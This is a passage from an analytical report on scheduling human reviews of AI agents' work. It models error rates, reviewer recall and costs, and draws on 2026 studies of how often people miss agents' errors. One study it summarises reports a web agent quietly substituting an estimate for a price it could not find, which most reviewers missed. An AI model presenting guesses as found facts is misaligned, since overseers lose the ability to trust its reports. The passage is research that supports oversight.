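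That leaves reading as the main difference between schedules, and the amount depends almost entirely on the stage numbers. Each schedule's token count is between 75 and 85 times the sum of its review stage numbers. If the reviewer had read only new paragraphs, reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 would have taken no more reading than reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, and reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 would have taken slightly less.

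Scores for the web pages differed more between schedules. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the highest score, but near-equal intervals were only 0.18 points behind, which is within the standard errors. The other schedule with rising intervals, with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, scored 0.52 points below the highest. The two schedules that bunched all their reviews together, one early and one late, had the lowest scores of the five. Late reviews can miss required content. The page for World Health Day 2026 had the right title and the required news section with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, but the news section was missing with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9.

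The results agree with Luo and Ding's theorem, as they conclude, but the test was easy to pass because the theorem rules out only intervals that shrink. Of the five schedules with reviews, four satisfy it, including the near-equal one that the paper presents as a contrast. The fifth had its first review at stage 7, which makes it a poor schedule for reasons mostly unrelated to the theorem. Intervals of 4, 3 and 2 stages would have been a better test.

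The paper also finds values of f and r for which the procedure returns the winning schedules, such as f = 0.2 and r = 0.4 for reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. These values were fitted to the results afterwards rather than measured, and f = 0.5 with r = 0.3 would justify the near-equal schedule just as well.

The agent received advice from the same language model that later scored its work, which probably made reviews look more useful than they are. This bias should affect all the schedules with reviews, though perhaps not equally. A human reviewer might skim a draft on the third reading, which would save time but could leave more errors in later stages.

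### Error rates that fall during a run

Computing also offers a reason for longer intervals later on that doesn't depend on rereading. *Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs*, by Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues, proves that equal intervals are best, but the proof assumes a constant failure rate.

Engineers often use a Weibull distribution to describe how failure rates change over time. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a shape below 1 means a falling one. At 0.5, for example, the rate after four hours is half the rate after one hour. *Checkpointing strategies to protect parallel jobs from non-memoryless fail-stop errors* (Benoit, Perotin and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the rate falls, saves should get further apart as time passes since the last failure. With a shape above 1, the rate rises and saves should get closer together.

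Ling, Mi and Lin show in *A Variational Calculus Approach to Optimal Checkpoint Placement* that the best frequency of saves at any moment is proportional to the square root of the failure rate at that moment. This amounts to using Young's formula with the current value of M instead of the average. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats hidden failures similarly, with a frequency of checks that varies over time.

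The table applies the square-root rule to four reviews of a ten-hour task, with the last review at the end. The final column compares the expected lost work with that of equal intervals, assuming silent errors rare enough for the simple formulas to hold. The error rate here depends on the time since the task started.

| Error rate | Reviews after (hours) | Intervals (hours) | Change in lost work |
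|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (shape 0.5) | 1.6, 4.0, 6.8, 10 | 1.6, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 | −8% |
| Constant (shape 1) | 2.5, 5.0, 7.5, 10 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Rising (shape 1.5) | 3.3, 5.7, 7.9, 10 | 3.3, 2.4, 2.2, 2.1 | −3% |

These gains are small for the same reason that a slightly wrong interval adds little overhead. Ling and colleagues found a similar result for a machine that failed every 60 hours on average, with a failure distribution of shape 1.5, and took one minute to save a checkpoint. The best fixed interval was 1.41 hours. Varying the interval reduced the overhead by about two and a half minutes per failure, or 3%.

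The gain can be much larger when failures are frequent at the start. Benoit and colleagues simulated machines whose parts often fail early in their lives. A schedule that adapts to the failure rate cut total running time by a factor of 1.9 on average, compared with Young's and Daly's equal intervals. The factor was as high as 4.2 on recently installed machines. An interval based on the long-run average failure rate is presumably far too long for such a machine, which may seldom get through one without a crash. But Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider equal intervals good enough in many situations, which agrees with El-Sayed and Schroeder's replay of real failure logs.

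The observed error rate can fall during a run even if no agent improves. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent makes an error every 4 hours on average because it has misunderstood something, and in the other half it makes one every 40 hours. At the start, the reviewer can't tell which kind a run is, so the expected rate is one error per 7.3 hours. After 8 hours without an error, the chance that the run is a bad one has dropped from 50% to 14%, and the expected rate is one error per 17.6 hours. By the square-root rule, the review interval should then be about 1.6 times as long as at the start.

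An early rejection has the opposite effect. If the agent makes an error almost immediately, the chance that the run is a bad one rises to 91%. The reviewer should therefore lengthen the interval after each accepted review and shorten it after a rejection, instead of following a schedule fixed in advance. The calculation assumes that reviews catch every error. If the reviewer misses some, an accepted review is weaker evidence that the run is going well.

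### Error rates that rise

The error rate may also rise during a task. An agent might lose track of its instructions as the record of its work grows, or build on earlier mistakes that nobody noticed. The hardest part of the task may come last, as when a programmer combines separately written parts. If the error rate rises, reviews should become more frequent towards the end. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same advice for inspecting machines that wear out and whose faults stay hidden until someone looks.

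This works against the rising intervals in Luo and Ding's model. If late reviews take longer because the person rereads everything, but late errors are also more common, the two effects partly cancel, and equal intervals may be close to optimal. Without evidence about how the error rate changes over a run, equal intervals are a reasonable default. The main exception is an early review to check that the agent has understood the task, because catching errors early saves the most work.

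A review also doesn't have to happen at exactly the planned moment. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues calculate how much efficiency programs lose when they can save only at certain points. With a crash every 8 hours, a 20-minute save and a chance to save every 20 minutes, a program is still about 99% as efficient as it would be with perfect timing. A reviewer can similarly wait until the agent has finished a function or a section, when the work is easier to judge.

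## What human reviewers catch and what their time costs

Most of the formulas so far assume a reviewer who catches every error. In experiments from 2026, people who checked an agent's finished work caught roughly 40 to 55% of the errors and took about four to nine minutes to check a short task. Recall (q), the share of errors a review catches, affects the total cost and the best interval. Lower recall can shorten or lengthen the best interval, depending on whether a reviewer who misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

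### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent while it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

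In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

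For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and compared it with the standard one. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The average time to find an error fell from 271 seconds with the standard interface to 230 with the new one, although with so few participants this could be chance. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful gain.

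The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came entirely from the good answers, of which people rejected two with the standard interface and none with the new one. But when people missed an error, the new interface raised their average confidence in the wrong answer from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

### Defects that pass the tests

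In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each. For each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before submitting it. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

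Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They recognised a few more but failed to fix them, so recall was about 45%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. Fix rates varied even more by defect, from 8% to 75%.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but their extra checks often could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but misread the evidence in five of them.

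The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second half, but they were better at choosing what to check. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but telling reviewers which errors they missed could raise recall with little effort.

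### How long a review takes

The table combines the different interfaces within each study.

| Study | Errors caught | Good work rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | 36 of 69 (52%) | 3 of 36 | 6.5 to 8.7 min |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new and standard interface | 26 of 48 (54%) | 2 of 48 | 3.7 to 3.9 min |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 28 of 71 fixed (39%) | not reported | 5.8 min if missed, 10.8 min if caught |

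These times are not directly comparable. The first row includes thinking aloud, which slows people down, and the second comes from an experiment with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The third covers the whole task, including the time to instruct the agent and repair the code, so when people caught a defect, part of the extra five minutes went into repairs.

None of the three experiments varied the amount of work under review, so their review times can't be split into a fixed cost (c) and a reading cost (r). Participants also had no other work to interrupt, as in the 48-person study of scheduled checks, so the times leave out part of the fixed cost.

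### How recall changes the interval

Suppose each review catches a surviving error with probability q, whatever happened at earlier reviews. It then takes 1/q reviews on average to catch an error, so the agent loses about 1/q intervals instead of one. The overhead per unit of work is

c/k + wk/(qM)

which is lowest at

k = √(qcM/w), where it equals 2√(cw/(qM))

If q is 0.5, the best interval is 29% shorter and the overhead 41% higher than with perfect recall. In the running example, with a 5-minute review and an error every 1,000 minutes, the interval falls from 71 to 50 minutes and the overhead rises from 14.1% to 20%. If the reviewer also has to read the redone work, w becomes w + r, as before. All this assumes the agent has kept its older saves.

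The overhead depends on c/q, the cost of a review divided by its recall, so a more thorough review lowers the overhead only if it raises recall by a larger percentage than it raises the cost. In the second web study, reviews with the list of requirements took 35% longer than those with the linked text and caught 25% more errors. The two were about equally good by this measure, although reviewing with the list would leave fewer errors in the finished work.

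Some errors remain even after the last review. If errors are equally likely throughout a task and each review has a 50% chance of catching an error (q = 0.5), a single review at the end leaves half of them uncaught. Four equally spaced reviews leave 23%, and eight leave 12%. These figures assume that a reviewer is as likely to catch an error that earlier reviews missed as a new one.

### Errors that the same reviewer keeps missing

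In practice, each review is probably not an independent chance to catch an error. A reviewer who accepted a misreading of the task because it looked reasonable will probably accept it again. Many reviewers also read only the new work, so they can notice an old error only through its effects on that work. Errors tend to enter early, so a missed one can affect most of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs and found that the median error entered 18% of the way through.

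At the opposite extreme from independence, the reviewer catches a share q of errors at the first review and never catches the rest. Shorter intervals do nothing about errors that the reviewer can't see, so only the visible ones matter for the schedule. Those occur once every M/q, which gives

k = √(cM/(qw))

Low recall now makes the best interval longer instead of shorter. The table compares the two cases with perfect recall, using the same example.

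| Assumption | Best interval | Overhead | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches every error at the first review | 71 min | 14.1% | None |
| Each review catches half of the surviving errors | 50 min | 20% | Fewer with each further review |
| The reviewer never notices half of the errors | 100 min | 10% | Half, at any interval |

The low overhead in the last row is misleading because it leaves out the harm that the remaining errors do. An interval of 71 minutes is a good compromise, since it raises the overhead by only 6% in either of the other two cases. Someone who doesn't know whether a reviewer's misses are independent can therefore keep this interval, but should expect higher overhead or more surviving errors.

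In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues' totals imply that 6 of the 35 people with two usable results fixed both silent defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had the same 40% chance of fixing each defect, the expected numbers would be 5.6, 16.8 and 12.6. These are close to the actual numbers, so there was no clear split between good and bad reviewers. Some defects were much harder to find than others. Nobody reviewed the same code twice, so we don't know whether a second look would have helped.

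The formula underestimates the loss when some errors are harder to catch than others, even if every review is independent. Suppose half of errors are easy and half are hard, and each review has a 75% chance of catching an easy error and an 8% chance of catching a hard one. Average recall is then about 42%, which suggests a loss of 2.4 intervals per error. The actual average is 6.9, because a hard error takes an average of 12.5 reviews to catch. After ten reviews, 43% of the hard errors would remain.

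For these errors, a different kind of check, such as a second reviewer or a test written for a specific requirement, should help more than another review by the same person. But general tests can make reviewers less careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the same company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Tests allow longer review intervals only if the reviewer can find the errors that the tests miss, and a reviewer who relies on the test results has a recall close to zero for those errors.

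The developers also did much of their oversight before there was finished work to review. They configured the agent, planned the task with it and watched it work. In the formulas, this mostly increases M, the mean work between errors, rather than recall. It also takes time that the formulas do not count as review time.

### Rejecting good work

Reviewers sometimes reject correct work. In the second and third web studies combined, people misjudged 5 of 84 correct answers (6%). With the standard interface, they misjudged 2 of 24 (8%).

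A reviewer may wrongly reject a good interval, with probability a. Each wrong rejection makes the agent redo k units of work, and there are 1/k reviews per unit, so the average loss is about aw per unit whatever the interval. A wrong-rejection rate of 8% therefore adds about 8% to the agent's work, or slightly more with the repeated reviews, but hardly changes the best interval.

The result changes if longer intervals cause more false alarms, which could happen because they contain more work that might look wrong. False alarms then act like additional errors and favour shorter intervals. With independent reviews and a recall of 0.5, one false alarm per 1,000 minutes of work would shorten the best interval in the example from 50 to 41 minutes.

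When the agent makes few errors, most rejections may be mistaken. If it makes an error every 1,000 minutes and is reviewed every 50 minutes, 20 reviews lead to one justified rejection. A reviewer who also rejects 8% of good work adds about 1.5 unjustified rejections, so three out of five rejections discard good work. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because half of the answers in the experiment were wrong and participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who rarely sees an error will probably reject less good work but also miss more errors.

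### When reviews outnumber careful readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the codebase. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

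The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were probably quick, although a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also approve without comment.

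After the first human review, pull requests by AI also took about 20% longer to be accepted or closed than others of similar size by the same developers. This time includes waiting, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses defects that nobody has found yet.

Review of AI-assisted code is often light in open-source software too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of accepted pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied another large set of pull requests and found that humans reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI. The share was lower for those with signs of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the study weighted the results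 by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, fewer than 30% of pull requests had a human review.

Frequent reviews can also reduce a reviewer's attention. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers would catch a smaller share of defects after a long series of good results, when they have the least reason to suspect an error.

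Fading attention can cancel the whole benefit of a shorter interval. Suppose a reviewer has enough attention for one careful review per 100 minutes of the agent's work, with a recall of 0.5, and recall falls in proportion when reviews are more frequent. At 50-minute intervals, recall is 0.25, so the reviewer catches an error at the fourth review on average instead of the second. The agent loses 200 minutes per error either way, but reviewing takes up 10% of the time instead of 5%. If the hurried reviews also take half as long, the two schedules take the same total time.

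Many agents in use nevertheless stop often. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey with 306 responses and 20 interviews, found that 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. If an intervention costs as much as 100 of the agent's steps, the exact formula for silent errors gives ten steps as the best interval only if the agent errs about once every 11 steps. If an intervention costs as much as five steps, the agent would have to err about once every 30 steps. Either these agents make frequent errors, or people intervene for other reasons, such as to approve an action or supply missing information.

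### Choosing which work to review

When attention is scarce, reviewers can concentrate on the work most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and a rule then selected which answers to send to a clinician.

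Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence made its wrong answers easier to pick out. An agent that signals its doubts well can therefore save reviewers' time even if it makes no fewer errors.

These percentages depend on an assumption about how well clinicians review, which the study did not measure. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone picks cases at random, and the reviewer corrects a share q of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. To raise accuracy from A to Y, the reviewer must see a share of cases equal to

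(Y − A)/(q(1 − A))

Raising accuracy from 72.5% to 76% then requires reviewing 13% of cases if reviewers catch every error, and 25% if they catch half. Chatrath and colleagues' percentages are higher, presumably because they also required statistical evidence from a separate set of cases. Missed errors also limit how much review can improve accuracy. If reviewers catch half of the errors, reviewing every case once would raise accuracy only to 86%.

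## A worked example: reviewing a 16-hour software task

Suppose a company gives an agent a software task that would take a skilled person 16 hours. To choose a review interval, the company needs to know the mean amount of work between errors (M) and the prices of the reviewer's and the agent's time. There is indirect evidence for M, but most of the prices below are assumptions.

An hour of work here means what a skilled person new to the project would do in an hour. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

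### From time horizons to M

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It uses the results to work out each agent's time horizon. The 50% horizon, T50, is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, and T80 is the length it completes 80% of the time.

If errors occur at a constant rate and any error fails the task, the chance of completing t hours of work is exp(−t/M). Setting this to 50% and then to 80% gives two estimates of M:

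M = T50/0.693 and M = T80/0.223

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The first figure gives an M of at least 23 hours and the second about 14 hours, whereas the two values would be equal if the error rate were constant.

Noise could explain part of the gap, since METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But older data show a gap in the same direction. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found it was roughly a fifth.

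### Does the error rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord made the case for a constant failure rate in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which treats a long task as a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its success rate halves each time the task grows by one T50, which makes T50 a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

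This curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Ord presented it as a rough description and pointed out that it did not fit people's results. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Mixing the results of stronger and weaker participants could also produce this pattern, even if each participant had a constant failure rate.

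Ord changed his mind in February 2026, when he accepted a new analysis of METR's data in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analysis used the Weibull distribution, in which a shape parameter below 1 means that the error rate falls as a task goes on. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. Newer models made fewer errors at every stage of a task, but their shape parameter was hardly different from that of older models.

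A Weibull curve can match both of Mythos Preview's horizons. If T50 is exactly 16 hours, its shape parameter must be 0.69. The table compares this curve with the two constant rates.

| Length of work | Constant rate, M = 14 | Constant rate, M = 23 | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 84% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 71% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 32% | 50% | 50% |

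An M of 14 is close to the falling-rate curve at four hours but much too pessimistic at 16. T80 is the better basis for M here because the prices below put the best interval near four hours. In general, M should come from the measured horizon closest to the interval being considered.

For very short intervals, even the falling-rate curve is a guess. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. These data therefore don't establish how much work an agent can do with a 1% risk of error.

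The falling rate also has more than one possible cause. The analysis compared tasks of different lengths and did not record when in each run the agent went wrong. A mixture of easy and nearly impossible tasks would therefore make the rate appear to fall, and there is evidence for such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

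The cause affects what happens after a rejection. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, a reply to Ord's work, argues that a new agent starts again at the high early error rate, so splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry. If each review also reset the error rate, four 4-hour intervals would contain a total of 1.06 errors on average, compared with 0.69 in one 16-hour run. An agent that keeps its files and its memory of the task may avoid some of this, but we can't tell how much from METR's data.

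### Failing a task and making an error

Even with a constant rate, M = T80/0.223 measures the work between failures, which is not quite the work between errors, because an agent may make several mistakes in a successful run and correct them all. A reviewer doesn't need to catch those mistakes, so leaving them out of M does no harm.

Other differences make the estimate of M too long. METR uses self-contained, clearly specified tasks that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A reviewer may reject code that is hard to maintain or solves the wrong problem, even if it passes every test. Each rejection counts as an error for M, although METR would count the run as a success.

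In the other direction, a failed task doesn't always mean that all the work was lost. An agent that meets nine of ten requirements may need to redo only the tenth. The formula for silent errors counts the whole interval as lost, as if the first mistake had spoiled everything after it. This assumption suits long tasks as METR defines them, which people can't easily split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour problems would count as one-hour tasks, and an error in one would leave the others intact.

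Some kinds of work have no usable horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that on some benchmarks, the link between how long tasks take humans and how often models succeed was too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. More recent tests raise a similar problem for work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An M based on coding tasks would be badly wrong for such work.

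### What five schedules cost

The example uses the following inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean work between errors, M | 14 hours | METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, with a constant rate |
| Reviewer's pay | $100 per hour | Assumption |
| Fixed review cost, c | 10 minutes, or $16.67 | Assumption |
| Reading cost, r | 5 minutes, or $8.33, per hour of work | Assumption |
| Redo cost, w | $5 per hour of work | Assumption |
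| Recall, q | 1 | Assumption, relaxed below |

No known study measures all of these inputs on the same tasks, but the review times are at least plausible. Suh and colleagues' interviewees mostly needed one to two hours to make sense of a run of one to four hours. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, such a run contains work that would take a person 4 to 16 hours, and the assumptions above give a review time of 30 to 90 minutes for that much work.

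With the exact formula for silent errors, the average cost per hour of finished work, including the first attempt, is

cost = (c/k + r + w) · exp(k/M)

For a 4-hour interval, the part in brackets is $4.17 + $8.33 + $5, or $17.50. The agent needs exp(4/14) = 1.33 attempts on average, which brings the cost to $23.29 per hour. The table shows this and four other intervals.

| Interval | Attempts per interval | Reviews in all | Reviewer's time | Cost per hour of work | Cost of the whole task |
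|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.07 | 17.2 | 4.3 h | $32 | $516 |
| 2 hours | 1.15 | 9.2 | 3.1 h | $25 | $400 |
| 4 hours | 1.33 | 5.3 | 2.7 h | $23 | $373 |
| 8 hours | 1.77 | 3.5 | 3.0 h | $27 | $437 |
| 16 hours | 3.14 | 3.1 | 4.7 h | $45 | $721 |

The exact optimum is a review every 3.6 hours. That doesn't divide evenly into 16, but a 4-hour interval costs only 6 cents more per hour. Any interval from two to eight hours costs at most 18% more than the optimum.

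In this example, reviewing only at the end takes more of the reviewer's time than reviewing every hour. The agent finishes the task without an error in only 32% of attempts, so the reviewer has to read about three 16-hour attempts, on average, to get one without an error.

A person paid $100 an hour would cost $1,600 for the task, more than four times as much as the agent with a review every four hours. This somewhat understates the agent's advantage, because people make mistakes too, and the $1,600 includes nothing for reviewing or correcting their work.

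Long tasks show the value of intermediate reviews most clearly. *Agent Economics: A BOTEC on Feasibility*, another response to Ord (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation), argues that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows only in proportion to it. If so, cheaper computing would hardly help beyond a certain length. The prices above give the same result when the only review is at the end. The agent becomes more expensive than a person at about 28 hours, and a 40-hour task costs $239 per hour.

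Reviews remove the exponential growth, because an error can't destroy work from before the last accepted point. With a review every four hours, the 40-hour task costs $23 per hour, the same as the 16-hour task. This works only if the reviewer can judge unfinished work. If nobody can tell whether the work is right until it is finished, the only useful review is at the end, and the exponential growth remains.

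### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and finds the best interval again.

| Change | Best interval | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 h | $23 |
| M = 7 hours | 2.4 h | $29 |
| M = 23 hours, from the 50% horizon | 4.8 h | $21 |
| M = 112 hours, eight times as long | 11.2 h | $16 |
| Fixed review time of 20 minutes | 4.8 h | $29 |
| Reading time of 10 minutes per hour of work | 2.9 h | $34 |
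| Reviewer paid $150 per hour | 3.8 h | $32 |
| Agent's work at $50 per hour | 1.9 h | $77 |

Making the agent eight times as reliable lowers the cost by less than a third. Computing everything once and reading it once costs $13.33 per hour however reliable the agent is, and an agent with an M of 112 hours is already close to that floor. Getting below the floor requires reading less or reading faster. On this 16-hour task, reviewing the more reliable agent's work once, at the end, costs about the same as reviewing it twice, roughly $16.60 per hour.

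That improvement could come in about 11 months on METR's kind of task. An eightfold increase is three doublings, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The article also says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, M is 58 hours, the best interval is about 8 hours, and the cost is $18 per hour. An 80% horizon would be a better basis. If it were a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, as in Kwa and colleagues' data, the best interval would be about 6 hours.

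The reviewer's pay affects the cost more than the interval, because c and r both rise with pay. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison in which agents and people tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, including the computing for experiments, and the best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. For research of this kind, $5 may be far too low an estimate of what an agent costs to do an hour's worth of human work. At $50, the interval should be half as long.

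A rough estimate of M is enough to choose a good review interval. Lee's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to an M between 7 and 95 hours, which puts the best review interval between 2.4 and 10.3 hours. For any M in that range, reviewing every 4 hours costs at most about 10% more than reviewing at the best interval, although the cost itself varies from about $30 per hour at the lowest M to $18 at the highest.

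How the error rate changes over time also matters little. If it falls during each interval but resets after each review, the best interval is 4.8 hours and the cost is still about $23. If it instead keeps falling across intervals, reviewing every four hours costs about $21.

A larger doubt is that METR's tasks may not resemble the company's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents. On that work, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. If the failure rate is constant, M is 72 minutes at OpenAI and 40 minutes at Google.

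| Source of the 80% horizon | M | Best interval | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Mythos Preview | 14 h | 3.6 h | $23 |
| OpenAI's internal work, as adjusted | 72 min | 45 min | $67 |
| Google's internal work | 40 min | 29 min | $98 |

At Google's figure, the agent with its reviewer costs almost as much as a person doing the work alone. The two cost the same when M is about 39 minutes.

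The last two figures are rougher than the others. Experts who know a project can often do in minutes what takes a newcomer an hour, so an hour of internal work may contain far more code than an hour of METR's. That code would also take longer to read and redo, which the table ignores. On the other hand, with a falling error rate, the agents would do better on longer stretches of work than these constant rates suggest. Still, if a company took M from METR's chart but its agents needed correcting every hour, its review interval would be several times too long. The company could discover this by counting rejections in the first few days of use.

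The formula also leaves out the cost of work that the agent can never do right. For instance, the agent might be unable to do the work in one 4-hour interval in ten, while its overall chance of success is still 75%. If the company gives up after three rejections, it has spent $210 on such an interval and then pays a person $400 to do the work. The average cost over all intervals rises from $23 to $34 per hour. A shorter interval would make each failed attempt cheaper, but the agent still couldn't do the work.

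### A reviewer who catches half of the errors

Perfect recall is the least realistic of the assumptions, since reviewers in experiments caught only about half of the errors. Suppose that each review has a 50% chance of catching any error still present, so that an error costs about two intervals instead of one. On a very long task, the cost with a 4-hour interval becomes

(c/k + r + w) · (1 + (exp(k/M) − 1)/q) = $17.50 × 1.66 = $29

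On the 16-hour task, the expected bill for a 4-hour review interval rises only from $373 to $376, because the reviewer sometimes accepts finished work that contains an error. The company avoids the cost of the rejections the reviewer should have made, but it gets a faulty product in 25% of cases.

| Interval | Bill with perfect recall | Bill with recall of 0.5 | Chance of an error in the accepted work |
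|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $516 | $542 | 7% |
| 2 hours | $400 | $425 | 14% |
| 4 hours | $373 | $376 | 25% |
| 8 hours | $437 | $355 | 39% |
| 16 hours | $721 | $349 | 52% |

When recall is poor, the single final review appears to cost the least, but more than half of the results are wrong. A company that judged its schedule only by spending on agents and reviewers would choose the worst row of the table.

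Comparing the rows requires an estimate of how much an undetected error would cost. Reviewing every 2 hours instead of every 4 adds about $50 to the bill and lowers the chance of a faulty result by 12 percentage points, which is worth it if an undetected error costs more than about $430. Going from 2-hour to hourly reviews is worth it only if such an error costs more than about $1,700. In software that many people will use, an undetected error could easily cost more than either amount.

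These percentages assume that reviews are independent. If the reviewer keeps missing the same errors, extra reviews are worth less than this.

### Waiting for the reviewer or working on

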